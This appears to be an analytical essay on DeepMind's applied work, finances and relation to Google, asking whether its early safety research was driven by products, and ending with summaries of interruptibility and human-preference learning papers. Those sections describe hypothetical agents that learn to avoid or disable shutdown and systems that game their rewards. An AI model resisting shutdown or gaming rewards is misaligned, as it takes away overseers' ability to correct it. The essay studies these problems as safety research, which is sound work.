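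Under a September 2015 agreement, the Royal Free trust gave DeepMind about 1.6 million partial patient records to test the app, including information that identified the patients, as Inside Privacy reported. On 3 July 2017 the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, ruled in *Royal Free* (2017) that the trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act and had not adequately told patients how it would use their data. In a blog post, *Four lessons NHS Trusts can learn from the Royal Free case*, the Commissioner added that the trust had assessed the privacy risks only after handing over the records, and had not shown that a test needed so many.

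The trust had argued that patients implicitly consent to staff sharing their records for treatment. The National Data Guardian (2016), who advises the NHS on patient confidentiality, pointed out that the hospital was only testing Streams on a small scale and not yet using it for treatment.

The ruling was against the Royal Free, not DeepMind, because the law treated DeepMind as a "data processor" acting on the hospital's instructions. The Commissioner asked the trust to sign a formal undertaking that included finding a proper legal basis for the project and commissioning an audit. DeepMind still accepted part of the blame. In *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*, the company admitted that it had underestimated the complexity of the NHS and its rules on patient data. It said it had thought about what nurses and doctors wanted but too little about patients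 and the public, and wrote, "We got that wrong, and we need to do better."

DeepMind had by then appointed nine unpaid outsiders to review its health work each year. They had their own budget, unrestricted access and no non-disclosure agreements, terms that Hetan Shah of the Royal Statistical Society praised in comments to the Science Media Centre. The panel was willing to challenge the company that appointed it. Its first report, published two days after the ruling, agreed that the original deal was "illegal", according to the BBC's *Google NHS deal rebuked again by DeepMind panel*. In 2018 the panel pressed DeepMind to explain how it meant to make money from health care, according to BloombergQuint's *Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit Model, Panel Says*.

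DeepMind claimed that it had invited these reviewers long before regulators or the press criticized it. The panel says it was announced in February 2016, which supports this claim. But the Science Media Centre says DeepMind asked the members in June 2016, close to the start of the Commissioner's year-long investigation.

### What kinds of failure were possible?

The table gives the year of first use where DeepMind or the user published it, and otherwise the year of the announcement.

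| System | Year | User | Cost of a failure | Main safety problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaveNet | 2017 | Google Assistant | A garbled or unpleasant voice | Speech quality |
| Streams | 2017 | NHS hospitals | Delayed treatment, or exposed patient records | Privacy and reliability |
| Battery and brightness | 2018 | Android phones | A slow app or a dim screen | Reliability |
| Wind forecasts | 2018 | Google's wind farms | Broken promises to the grid and lost income | Reliability |
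| App recommendations | 2019 | Play Store | Unsuitable apps, and good ones that nobody sees | Wrong goal |
| Arrival times | 2020 | Google Maps | A late arrival | Reliability |
| Video compression | 2022 | YouTube | Blurred or oversized videos | Wrong goal |

The two "wrong goal" entries describe mild problems. An installation is an imperfect sign that somebody wanted an app, since people install some apps they regret. Mandhane and colleagues measured video quality by comparing the compressed picture with the original pixel by pixel, which is not quite how a viewer judges it. Neither mistake would be catastrophic, and Google could change either measure if users complained.

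WaveNet could also be misused. Van den Oord and Dieleman advertised that it could mimic any human voice but did not discuss how a fraudster might use it.

Most of these systems were also unlike the ones that worried DeepMind's safety researchers. WaveNet and the battery, wind and Maps systems learned to imitate or predict from records, not by reinforcement learning. The YouTube project, which DeepMind described as MuZero's first step towards a real-world task, came too late to explain what the safety team was studying in 2016. The cooling system is a more plausible explanation, because it chose actions that affected a physical plant.

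### Did Streams lead to the ethics unit?

The health work changed how DeepMind handled data. It replaced its first Royal Free contract with a much more detailed one in 2016, published its later NHS contracts and began holding public meetings. DeepMind presented these changes as lessons from its mistakes, and they closely match critics' complaints.

The link to DeepMind Ethics & Society is weaker. DeepMind launched this research unit on 3 October 2017, three months after the ruling and a day before WaveNet arrived in Google Assistant. The unit would study AI's effects on society through public events and research in the humanities and social sciences. Legassick and Harding (2017) gave a general reason for the launch in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, writing that technologists must take responsibility for the ethical and social impact of their work.

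AI Business' *Google's DeepMind Forms New AI Ethics Group* reported that the ethics unit had been in development for 18 months. Work on it therefore began around April 2016, more than a year before the ruling, so the ruling can't have prompted it. DeepMind's health work still might have, since the company had set up its health division only two months before work on the unit began and already held the Royal Free's records. The unit was also separate from the ethics board that DeepMind's founders had asked for when they sold the company, as Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI’s potential impact on society* (2017) noted.

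DeepMind's technical safety research was separate from its ethics unit, although the company used similar language about both. Announcing the unit, Legassick and Harding wrote that all AI applications should remain under "meaningful human control" (quoted in IndustryWeek's *Alphabet's DeepMind Forms Ethics Unit for Artificial Intelligence*, 2017). In its review of the year, DeepMind (2017) used the same phrase for the aim of its "established technical safety team", which it described separately from the new unit and which worked on future systems. That team could have learned little about such systems from Streams, because the failure was in how people shared patients' records and the app contained no AI that could have pursued the wrong goal.

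## How was the applied work organised and paid for?

DeepMind divided its staff into a research stream and an Applied team, which did the work for Google and the NHS. Suleyman led the Applied team. According to 9to5Google, he was originally DeepMind's chief product officer and became head of Applied AI after Google bought the company in 2014. A start-up with a chief product officer presumably plans to make products, which fits the commercial plans on DeepMind's early website.

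The cooling project and the hospital work both belonged to Applied, as did DeepMind's first office abroad, at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. In May 2017, Pulse's *DeepMind's army of AI researchers in Mountain View is now over 20* reported that the office had grown to more than 20 people in less than six months. Its staff were helping Google's engineers build AI into the Play Store, advertising and shopping. All the fundamental research stayed in London, where DeepMind had around 400 people. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, had suggested that London was too far away for DeepMind to have much impact on Google. DeepMind's spokesperson said the new office would bridge that gap, citing the time difference.

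DeepMind does not seem to have published the size of the Applied team. The Mountain View office made up about 5% of the staff that Pulse counted, but that is only a minimum for the team's share, because many of Suleyman's people worked in London. By 2019 the part of the company that served its parent was called the "DeepMind for Google" team, according to a spokesperson quoted in City A.M.'s *Google-owned AI firm Deepmind suffers ballooning losses as debt mounts*.

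TechTalks' *DeepMind becomes profitable—and more enmeshed in Google’s business* (2021) describes a separate applied division whose projects were not directly related to the main laboratory's research on AGI. That is probably right about the formal structure, but people and ideas moved between the two, so it is hard to say how separate they were in practice. For example, Aäron van den Oord was the first author of both the original WaveNet paper and the paper on the faster version that DeepMind developed for Google's assistant.

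### What the accounts contain

DeepMind is a British company, so it has to file public accounts at Companies House. In 2017 it billed other Alphabet companies £54m, spent £200m on staff and lost £282m. The billing covered about 27% of staff costs and about 16% of total costs, which were roughly £336m (the revenue plus the loss).

The table shows these figures for 2016 to 2020. Business Insider reported the revenue and losses for 2016 and 2017, and Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research* reported the staff costs for 2016. The 2018 figures come from BNN Bloomberg. For 2019, Bloomberg's *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount* gives the revenue and losses, and The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m* gives the staff costs. The 2020 figures come from TechTalks.

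| Year | Revenue (£m) | Staff costs (£m) | Revenue as a share of staff costs | Profit or loss (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 40.3 | 104.7 | 38% | −126.6 |
| 2017 | 54.4 | 200 | 27% | −281.9 |
| 2018 | 102.8 | 398 | 26% | −470.2 |
| 2019 | 265.5 | 468 | 57% | −476.6 |
| 2020 | 826 | 467 | 177% | +44 |

Some of these figures are uncertain. BNN Bloomberg gives the 2017 loss as £302.2m, probably because it counted tax and Business Insider did not. ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* puts staff costs in 2019 at £473m, not £468m. Quartz noted that staff costs in 2016 included travel, office hardware and software, so DeepMind's revenue covered a somewhat larger share of wages alone than of staff costs as a whole. These differences don't change the overall pattern. DeepMind's revenue more than doubled between 2016 and 2018, but its staff costs nearly quadrupled,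 so it was moving further from covering its costs.

Nearly all the revenue came from inside the group. Hodson wrote that DeepMind billed the £54m to Alphabet companies, while a spokeswoman told Business Insider that turnover mostly reflected work for Google. A little may have come from elsewhere, perhaps from hospitals. By 2020 DeepMind was attributing its revenue to a research and development service agreement with "another group undertaking", meaning a single Alphabet company.

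DeepMind also paid a "management service fee" of £41.1m in 2016, which covered things like property and the running of its computer systems. Quartz doesn't say who received it, but DeepMind worked in a Google building and probably paid Google for much of this. If Google received the whole fee, the two companies charged each other almost the same amount that year.

Up to 2019, DeepMind relied mainly on its owner's support rather than on what it charged for its services, with loans filling the gap between revenue and costs. At the end of 2018 it owed £1.04bn, including an £883m loan from its owner. In 2019 Google's Irish subsidiary waived repayment of a £1.1bn loan, along with the interest. The loan was more than twice the £463m that DeepMind billed from 2016 to 2019. DeepMind's later accounts list a capital contribution of £1.115bn, which is almost certainly the same money.

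The accounts don't divide costs between teams, so a safety researcher's salary can't be traced to a particular source. But revenue was about a quarter of staff costs in 2017 and 2018, so the Applied team was not earning enough to pay for the rest of the laboratory, and most salaries at DeepMind must have depended on loans from Google.

### Why the revenue is weak evidence of demand

Any fee that Google pays DeepMind is inter-company revenue, which one company in a group charges another, and it isn't a reliable measure of how much Google values the work. Alphabet owns both companies, so the money stays within the group, and they agree the price between themselves. A higher price makes DeepMind look more successful without making Alphabet richer. Revenue from outside customers is a rough measure of how much they value what a company makes, because they can buy from someone else or not buy at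 all.

DeepMind's revenue tripled in 2020, from £265.5m to £826m, and it made its first profit. Its expenses rose only 9%, from £717m to £780m, and its staff costs hardly changed. Roughly the same workforce is unlikely to have become three times as useful to Google in a year. DeepMind gave no specific reason for the increase. An unnamed source told CNBC that it could be "creative accounting", and that what Alphabet pays for internal services "can be entirely arbitrary".

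A more mundane explanation appears in later accounts. DeepMind (2023) reported that it set its 2022 service fee by adding a margin to the expenses it incurred in performing the services, a method known as cost-plus pricing. The 2020 figures fit this method well, since revenue of £826m was about 6% more than expenses of £780m, but in 2019 revenue was only 37% of expenses. Most likely, Alphabet began paying for nearly everything DeepMind did, where before it had paid for some services and covered the rest with loans. This is an inference, because DeepMind's description dates from two years after the jump in revenue, but it would explain the figures without any surge in demand.

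If the cost-plus fee covered all of DeepMind's expenses, as the 2020 figures suggest, DeepMind's revenue would depend on how much it spent, whatever it spent the money on. For example, hiring a safety researcher who cost £300,000 a year would add about £318,000 to revenue, even if nobody at Google ever used her work.

More recent figures support the same conclusion. In its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024, DeepMind reported that turnover fell by £202m, from £1,527m to £1,325m, but profit rose from £113m to £174m. Expenses fell by £277m, which DeepMind attributed to lower charges from other group companies, and its margin over expenses rose from about 10% to 19%. The fall in revenue is not evidence that Google had lost interest in AI in 2024.

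But "entirely arbitrary" is an overstatement. Tax authorities generally expect companies in the same group to charge each other about what unrelated companies would, because otherwise a group could move its profits to wherever taxes are lowest. DeepMind's auditors, Ernst & Young, reviewed its policy on such prices for the 2024 accounts and tested the calculations. This is a reason to trust that DeepMind followed a method, but not that Google would have bought the same research from an unrelated company.

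DeepMind's accounts show that it had a formal customer that paid for its services, which matters for whether "pre-product" is a fair description. Data-centre operators asked for an automatic version of the cooling software, and that request is better evidence of demand for a particular system than DeepMind's turnover.

### The attempt to leave Google

While DeepMind was supplying Google, its founders were trying to separate it from the company. Google reorganised itself under Alphabet in 2015, and Hassabis hoped that DeepMind could become a standalone company in the new group, as Google's self-driving car unit, Waymo, soon did. People familiar with the discussions told journalists in 2025 that Alphabet executives, including Ruth Porat, then the finance chief, opposed the idea. They argued that AI was too strategic to give up, and that DeepMind had only one customer, Google, while Waymo could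 expect many.

The second objection helps explain the founders' plans. In his 2026 biography of Hassabis, Sebastian Mallaby writes that an independent DeepMind was to earn revenue from health care and financial trading. Both would have brought customers from outside Google. Suleyman already ran the health business. DeepMind discussed trading with the asset manager BlackRock from late 2015, then continued alone with more than 20 researchers and engineers. Former employees said its programs sometimes beat the market in simulations, but the project petered out.

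Neither business came close to supporting the laboratory. Axios, citing Mallaby's book, reports that Hassabis and Suleyman recruited Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, to pledge $1bn towards an independent DeepMind. DeepMind lost about $366m in 2017 and $572m in 2018, so the pledge would have covered less than three years of losses at the 2017 rate and less than two at the 2018 rate. It would have run out sooner if Google had stopped buying DeepMind's services.

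Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, resisted for much the same reason as Porat. By Mallaby's account, he argued that AI mattered to Google's search and cloud businesses. In 2017 he offered a compromise in which DeepMind's research on general AI would become a separate company and the Applied team would move into Google. That year Hassabis and other leaders told staff at a retreat in Scotland that they planned to break away.

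Lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to let DeepMind separate, according to Axios, but failed. Google instead absorbed parts of the applied side one at a time. It announced a new division, Google Health, on 8 November 2018, and five days later the news came that DeepMind's health team would join it. Hodson found through freedom of information requests that DeepMind had given its partner hospitals only three days' notice. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patients' data would never be linked with Google's products or services. DeepMind replied that no contract would move to Google without the hospitals' consent, and that Google could not use the data in its other products. Suleyman took leave in August 2019 and announced in December that he was joining Google. The research side remained in DeepMind until April 2023, when Google merged the whole of DeepMind with Google Brain,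 its other main AI laboratory.

Pichai knew what DeepMind supplied and had good reason to protect it, yet he proposed that Google keep the applied work and let the general-AI research go. That would have made little sense if Google's services had depended heavily on the research staff from day to day. The safety researchers worked on future systems, so they would presumably have left with the research half. Pichai therefore seems not to have regarded them as part of what Google needed for its products.

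This reading has limits. Pichai was negotiating, and it suited Google well to offer to keep the part with immediate uses and release the part that lost money. Much would also have depended on the terms, such as whether Google kept shares in the new company or rights to its discoveries. Two groups that can be formally separated may also still take up problems from each other's work, as these did with WaveNet's speed. A split in 2017 would have interrupted that kind of exchange, though the loss may have seemed small at the time.

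### Did Google press DeepMind to make money?

DeepMind was under pressure over its costs. Hodson reported in 2019 that Porat was paying attention to Alphabet's loss-making subsidiaries, and that AI researchers wondered privately whether DeepMind would be "Porated". Google Fiber, which was building an internet service, had already gone on hiatus when it became clear that the investment would take decades to pay off. DeepMind's losses made it a plausible target too. The Mountain View office and the takeover of the health team also suggest that Google wanted more from DeepMind than research on board games. In 2021 TechTalks warned that a laboratory with a single customer could steer its research towards whatever that customer would pay for soonest.

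That was a prediction, though, and the record up to then is mostly evidence against it. Google put up with DeepMind losses of more than £1.2bn from 2017 to 2019 and waived most of the debt that paid for them. Hodson himself wrote that Google had not interfered much with DeepMind so far, although he thought the health takeover might be a bad sign. He suggested several reasons for Google's patience. Larry Page, who ran Alphabet, was sympathetic to DeepMind's aims. DeepMind's successes brought good publicity when Google badly needed some. And researchers who left DeepMind might have gone to Facebook or Apple, so employing them was valuable even if they made nothing to sell.

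Hassabis seems to have resisted commercial work more than he sought it. In a 2024 documentary he praised the sale to Google for letting DeepMind run independently, stay away from products and do pure research, which leaves out the Applied team. Some people who described his career to journalists in 2025 said he had worked against efforts that might have brought Alphabet new revenue, such as the trading project. Staff were surprised that he did not make that project a priority, since he had been trying to free DeepMind from Google and needed outside income to do it.

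These sources were mostly anonymous, and some may have had grievances. The trading project may also have lapsed simply for lack of results, since financial markets are very hard to predict. Google's spokesperson said its teams constantly evaluate projects and prioritise those with the highest impact. But the general picture of a chief executive who put science first fits DeepMind's financial accounts, which show that staff costs far exceeded revenue for years.

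The two sets of reports are easier to reconcile if the pressure fell mainly on the applied side. The Applied team opened an office at Google's headquarters, and Google absorbed the health staff. Hodson found that researchers complained instead about the layers of internal approval they needed before submitting papers. DeepMind required this approval because it feared scaring the public with the prospect of AGI.

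The research side's position changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and Google hurried to catch up. When Google DeepMind (2023) announced the merger with Google Brain, Hassabis named Eli Collins vice-president of product on his leadership team, alongside the people who would run research.

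## Does a parent company with products make "pre-product" misleading?

After the 2023 merger, nobody could sensibly have called DeepMind pre-product. For the years before it, the answer depends on what the word means. It could mean at least five things:

- DeepMind sold no consumer product under its own name.
- It had no revenue.
- Nobody outside the laboratory was using its technology.
- It had no owner with products.
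- None of its products needed alignment techniques, which are methods for making an AI system pursue what its designers intend.

The table tests each of these at four dates: the month Google bought DeepMind, the month the press noticed three new safety researchers, the month DeepMind announced its automatic cooling system, and the year of its first profit.

| Sense of "pre-product" | January 2014 | November 2016 | August 2018 | 2020 |
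|---|---|---|---|---|
| No consumer product under its own name | True | True | True | True |
| No revenue | True | False | False | False |
| No technology in use | Probably true | False | False | False |
| No owner with products | True until the sale | False | False | False |
| No product that needs alignment techniques | True | Probably true | Probably true | Probably true |

DeepMind had about 50 employees at the time of the sale and had not commercialised anything, according to Fortune. Its first revenue came in 2016, according to company accounts cited in BusinessTech's *Google's new phone shows how a $400 million bet is starting to pay off*. In 2020 it still sold nothing to consumers. DeepMind sold its software to Alphabet companies such as Google and YouTube and had announced no deals outside the group, according to Becker's Hospital Review's summary of a CNBC report.

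The top row is true only with the qualifiers "consumer" and "under its own name". Millions of people heard WaveNet, but as the voice of Google's assistant. Streams was DeepMind's own app, but the people using it from January 2017 were hospital staff. If "pre-product" means having no product of one's own on the market, and hospitals count as a market, DeepMind stopped being pre-product that month.

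The bottom row of the table is a judgement, and the cooling system is the hardest case. From 2018 the system acted without a person checking each step, but its designers relied on fixed limits and conventional backup controls, so the entry is "probably true".

So by November 2016, when outsiders first noticed the safety group growing, DeepMind was no longer pre-product in three of the five senses.

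### The case that the word misleads

A critic could argue as follows:

1. By late 2016 people were using DeepMind's systems.
2. Google paid for those systems, and covered most of the laboratory's other costs with money from its own products.
3. Google could expect DeepMind to help it make more products later.
4. So DeepMind and its owner had commercial motives while the laboratory was hiring safety researchers.
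5. So it is misleading to call DeepMind's safety research pre-product.

Premise 1 is true, though it does not reach back to the safety hire that Legg dates to about 2013.

Premise 2 is also true, as the fees and loans in DeepMind's accounts show. In its own accounts, Alphabet kept DeepMind apart from Google's products. Until 2023 it reported DeepMind under "Other Bets", the category for ventures outside Google's main business. It then moved DeepMind to central corporate costs because of the laboratory's "increasing collaboration" with the rest of the group. This accounting is a fair sign of how separate Alphabet considered DeepMind, but it doesn't change who was paying for it.

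There is good evidence for premise 3 from the time of the sale. Search Engine Land's *DeepMind Buy Another Google “Moonshot” Of Sorts* cited a report by the technology site Re/code that DeepMind's staff would work with Google's search group, and closely with a team led by Google engineer Jeff Dean. In March 2016, Hassabis was already discussing how AI could improve phone assistants, according to Android Authority's *Google's DeepMind AI wants to make your smartphone virtual assistant better* (2016). DeepMind (2018) wrote that it joined Google partly because Google's experience in "building billion-user products" would bring DeepMind's breakthroughs to the world faster.

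That last statement comes from the announcement that Google was taking over DeepMind's health team, when the company had every reason to stress how well the two fitted together. Hassabis gave nearly the opposite account in the 2024 documentary, praising the sale for letting DeepMind stay away from products. The reports from 2014 are more useful because they were written before anyone had a later decision to explain, but even they are mixed. *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind* (Payne, 2014) quotes a Re/code passage in which sources called the purchase largely a "talent acquisition". But a company that pays $400 million or more for talent presumably hopes to use it.

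So step 4 follows, but step 5 doesn't without the further premise that the commercial motives had something to do with hiring the safety researchers. DeepMind could have wanted to sell speech software and, for separate reasons, wanted somebody to study dangerous machines.

Even without that premise, the critic can fairly complain that the word gives a misleading picture. A reader of "pre-product" will probably imagine the early start-up Hodson describes, in the attic of a terraced house in Bloomsbury. But by the end of 2016 DeepMind had a paying customer, an office on that customer's campus and software helping to run its buildings.

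### What did the products need?

A defender of the original claim can accept all of this and still argue that the claim is about what caused the safety research. On this view, a cooling controller or a speech model creates no demand for work on agents that resist being switched off or game their rewards.

A system has a reason to resist shutdown only if it can learn that staying on earns more reward, and it can resist only if one of its available actions makes shutdown less likely. As its designers described it, the cooling software met neither condition. It compared possible settings by their energy use, and nothing in that comparison favoured staying in control. Google's operators needed a reliable way to take back control of the plant, and ordinary engineering could provide one.

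DeepMind's Laurent Orseau studied the shutdown problem with Stuart Armstrong, whose institute at Oxford had no products. When the University of Oxford quoted them on possible uses for the work, their main example was taking control of a misbehaving robot. DeepMind is not known to have supplied Google with any robots. The safety researchers' later tests were just as remote from the applied work. Fortune (2017) described the researchers running algorithms in simple two-dimensional grid games.

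Gaming a reward is closer to what happened in the products. The fast version of WaveNet produced whispered speech until its engineers adjusted the training objective. Engineers can evidently run into a small problem of this kind in a product without needing a team to study such problems in general. Safe exploration may be different, because a cooling controller that learns from experience has to try new settings on a working plant.

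The reply is much weaker for DeepMind's machine learning safety team, one of two safety groups the company had by 2019. It studied whether present-day systems were robust, and whether anyone could prove that they would behave as specified. The other group, the technical AGI safety team, studied the risks of future, far more capable systems. *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind’s plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019) is an interview with the leader of the machine learning safety team, who had joined from Microsoft two years earlier. Kohli said he soon saw how important it was that DeepMind's techniques could be "safely deployed in the real world", and that all the founders agreed. He said his team worked on problems "which are happening today", while its sister team's problems were some years away.

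Kohli's stated reason for the work was the prospect of deployment. That is not quite product demand, because he didn't say that any Google service had needed his help, but it does mean that products had something to do with his team's part of DeepMind's safety research.

### Was Google paying for products it only expected?

The reply also assumes that demand for safety research comes only from existing products. A carmaker planning a driverless car will hire people to study crashes long before it has one to sell. Google could likewise have paid for safety research for products it was still planning.

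Kohli came close to giving such a reason. He rejected the idea that safety work is a tax on a company and compared it to wearing a seatbelt on a drive around the world. Somebody driving one kilometre will probably arrive safely without a belt, but on a very long drive, wearing one makes the driver much more likely to finish. An owner with long-term commercial plans could accept that argument without fearing AI or caring much about humanity.

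The strength of the objection depends on which products Google was expecting. If the expected product was AGI, the objection is almost impossible to refute. Every company that tries to build AGI hopes to have it one day, and an AGI that turned on its makers would be a terrible product. Someone who feared AGI and someone who planned to sell it eventually would therefore fund the same safety research, and hiring records wouldn't show which motive was behind it.

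A more testable version is that Google expected particular products and wanted safety research for them. An example would be the conversational phone assistant that, according to City AM, Hassabis described to the BBC as DeepMind's dream. The evidence is mostly against this version. In 2013 the sellers pressed for safeguards and obtained the ethics agreement that Hodson described. A buyer who wanted safer products would hardly have needed the sellers to insist on such an agreement.

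Legg probably made his first safety hire before Google bought DeepMind, but the timing is weaker evidence than it seems. Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating the sale, so DeepMind might have hired with a buyer in mind. Still, a part-time safety researcher seems unlikely to have impressed a buyer when AGI was, as Legg said on the Dwarkesh Podcast, still a fringe term.

Baidu and Facebook, which also had products, offer a rough comparison. Jack Clark, who writes about the AI industry, recorded the views of a research leader at each company in this period. Andrew Ng, who ran AI at Baidu, the Chinese search company, complained of an "evil AI hype circle" in which exaggerated fears attracted money to organisations that promised to prevent the danger. He called the funding "a massive misallocation of resources". Yann LeCun at Facebook said in mid-2016 that he did not think AI would become an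 existential threat. Both companies had good reason to expect products from AI, yet neither man was persuaded by this that such safety research was urgent. These are two people's opinions rather than evidence of whom their companies hired, and Google's executives may have thought differently. Still, they make it harder to believe that any company expecting AI products would have hired as DeepMind did.

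### Two imaginary laboratories

In one hypothetical case, a charity owns DeepMind, which has the same founders and the same contracts to supply Google and the hospitals. In another, Google owns DeepMind, which has the same founders but does no applied work. Each possible cause of the safety hiring leads to a different set of predictions for these two cases.

| Main cause of the safety hiring | Charity as owner, same contracts | Google as owner, no applied work |
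|---|---|---|
| Needs of the applied work | Same hiring | Little or none |
| Products that Google expected | Little or none | Same hiring |
| The founders' fears | Same hiring | Same hiring |

Nobody can run these experiments, but rough versions of both have happened. For about a year and a half after the sale, DeepMind was close to the laboratory with no applied work, since the hospital project began in July 2015 and its researchers joined the cooling project only in 2016. DeepMind seems to have been interested in safety before either project. Legg already had his part-time researcher, and Orseau and Armstrong finished their paper in time for a conference in June 2016. This is weak evidence, because they could have started the paper after the hospital work began.

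Armstrong's institute is the nearest case to the laboratory owned by a charity. The match is poor because the institute had no contracts like DeepMind's, but it does show that people took up the same problem without a commercial owner.

Both imaginary laboratories would therefore probably have hired people to study AGI safety, but they might have differed over a team like Kohli's. The one owned by a charity, with software running in hospitals and data centres, would have had good reason to set one up, while the one owned by Google, with nothing in use, might have waited.

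The comparison also assumes that the charity is as rich as Google, and almost no charity is. DeepMind's staff costs more than doubled in 2016, according to Quartz, and the laboratory could not have grown that fast without an owner willing to absorb the losses. Under a poorer owner, it would have been smaller and would most likely have had fewer safety researchers. Google's products therefore mattered to the safety research because their revenue funded much of it, even if the products gave nobody a reason to do it.

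Shah's team at Google DeepMind is a later example of safety hiring when a product needs safety work. According to Wiblin, the team now needs people who can implement ideas more than people who can devise them. In 2018, Leike wanted people with doctorates in machine learning, and nothing in the record from 2016 to 2018 suggests that Legg's team was recruiting to get fixes into Google's services.

### What DeepMind's staff said they were for

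DeepMind's researchers seldom described products as the point of their work. The company's mission from the start was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. But Hassabis insisted that the results be useful. "Games are just our training domain," he said in O'Reilly's *Chapter 8. DEMIS HASSABIS*, explaining that he wanted general algorithms for real-world problems. Hodson found that many employees felt closer to Hassabis and his mission than to their "revenue-hungry corporate parent".

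In Kohli's 2019 interview, the interviewer asked him to imagine listeners saying in five or ten years that DeepMind had made an amazing product that improved their lives, and to say what that product would most plausibly be. The interviewer suggested that this might already be happening through better maps or other online services. By then, Google's assistant was using WaveNet to generate speech and DeepMind's software was managing batteries on Android phones, so Kohli had real examples to choose from.

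Kohli named none of them. He said DeepMind thought about the question "in abstraction". It was working on intelligence as a general ability to solve many tasks, and it judged itself by the technologies it developed and what they made possible. The interviewer asked if this meant fundamental research rather than single applications. "Absolutely," Kohli said, but he added that tasks were extremely important because they showed researchers how much progress they were making. Earlier in the interview, when asked what might improve the world, he had talked about predicting the shapes of proteins, which could help design drugs.

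Kohli's answer is limited evidence. He also ran DeepMind's science programme, and somebody from Suleyman's side of the company might have answered with a list of Google services. DeepMind's spokespeople did emphasise products. When the 2018 accounts came out, one praised the "great strides" of the DeepMind for Google team, as City A.M. reported, and another later told CNBC that DeepMind was powering products that "enrich the lives of billions". Researchers talking to people interested in AI safety will stress different things from press officers explaining large losses. But Kohli ran the safety team whose work was closest to deployment, and if Google's products had determined its agenda, he had an easy opportunity to mention one.

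### How strongly can the claim be put?

"Pre-product" is the wrong word for DeepMind after 2016, and "product demand did not create its safety research" is too broad once Kohli's team existed. A more careful version would be:

*By about 2013, DeepMind was paying someone to work part-time on the safety of future AI systems, before it had revenue and probably before it had an owner with products or any technology in use. It later built a team for this work, and none of the systems it is known to have put into use by 2020 depended on that team's research on shutdown or reward gaming.*

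The first sentence is based on Legg's memory, and a contract or payroll record from 2013 would confirm or refute it. The second would be wrong if DeepMind had quietly supplied Google with a system that needed such research.

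## What did DeepMind's safety researchers work on, and where did their problems come from?

If the applied work shaped the safety team's research, there is probably evidence of it. The clearest evidence would be a paper that named a Google product as the reason for studying a problem, used the product's data, or tested a method on it. Papers might also list engineers from the Applied team as authors or thank them in the acknowledgements. Someone who worked at DeepMind at the time might also have said later that a product gave the safety team an idea.

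A shared author or an acknowledgement is weak evidence that a safety problem came from a product, because colleagues read each other's drafts for many reasons. Running an experiment on Google's software doesn't count as evidence, and neither does a general hope that the research will be useful, which most engineering papers express. A paper with no sign of a product's influence is harder to interpret. Researchers usually introduce a problem by citing published work, even if a conversation with a product team prompted it, and a company may not want its products' faults in print. One such paper therefore shows little about where its problem came from, though several years of papers whose examples all come from outside Google's products would be stronger evidence.

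### Switching off a robot

Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a hypothetical warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, which is the more important job. But it rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, a person has to shut it down and bring it in, so it gets no reward. Going out for a box is therefore worth about 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors. The designers set the rewards correctly, but the robot learns from the shutdowns as if they were part of the job. A more capable machine might learn in the same way to disable its off switch.

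Their remedy starts by treating an interruption as a temporary override of the agent's choices. Normally the agent follows its own policy, π, which gives the probability of each action. During an interruption it follows another policy, π′, such as "stop moving". The overall probability of an action *a* is

*θI* × π′(*a*) + (1 − *θI*) × π(*a*)

where *I* indicates how far the situation calls for an interruption, from 0 to 1, and *θ* limits how often the override takes effect. The limit starts below 1, so that the agent can still explore, and rises towards 1 over time. The agent is safely interruptible if it eventually learns to act as well as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again.

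Whether that happens depends on how the agent learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that estimate the long-run value of each action. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

- **Q-learning:** the reward, plus the discounted value of the *best* next action.
- **Sarsa:** the reward, plus the discounted value of the next action the agent *actually takes*.

An override changes what the agent does next but not which action is best. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is therefore already safely interruptible, while Sarsa is not unless it learns from the action it would have chosen without the override. They also proved a weaker result for an idealised agent that no real computer could run, but they ran no experiments.

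The problem was older than DeepMind's cooling work, which began in 2016. Orseau and Armstrong cited warnings by Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2014 that a superintelligent agent might resist shutdown, and built on a remedy Armstrong had proposed in 2015. Armstrong was also a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, according to MIRI's *new paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), which announced the work on 1 June.

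In an announcement by the Future of Humanity Institute, Armstrong said that interruptibility "has applications for many current agents". The institute gave the examples of a Mars rover training on Earth and an automated delivery vehicle. It did not mention self-driving cars, which Google was developing at the time.

### Learning a goal from people's choices

The next paper was a collaboration with OpenAI. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked how to train a system when nobody can write down a good reward. It is hard, for example, to define a clean table or a well-scrambled egg in terms of a robot's sensor readings, although people recognise either at a glance. Their method ran three processes at once:

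1. An agent acts and learns to maximise the reward that a neural network predicts.
2. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its predicted rewards fit the person's choices.

The third process needs a rule connecting rewards to choices. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the total predicted rewards in two clips, the probability that a person prefers the first is

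*e*^*R*₁ / (*e*^*R*₁ + *e*^*R*₂)

Equal totals give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives about 73%. Chess ratings use the same idea to turn the gap between two players' ratings into a chance of winning.

On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. On seven Atari games, the agent improved substantially on most with 5,500 comparisons, but it never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The method also taught behaviour for which no reward existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

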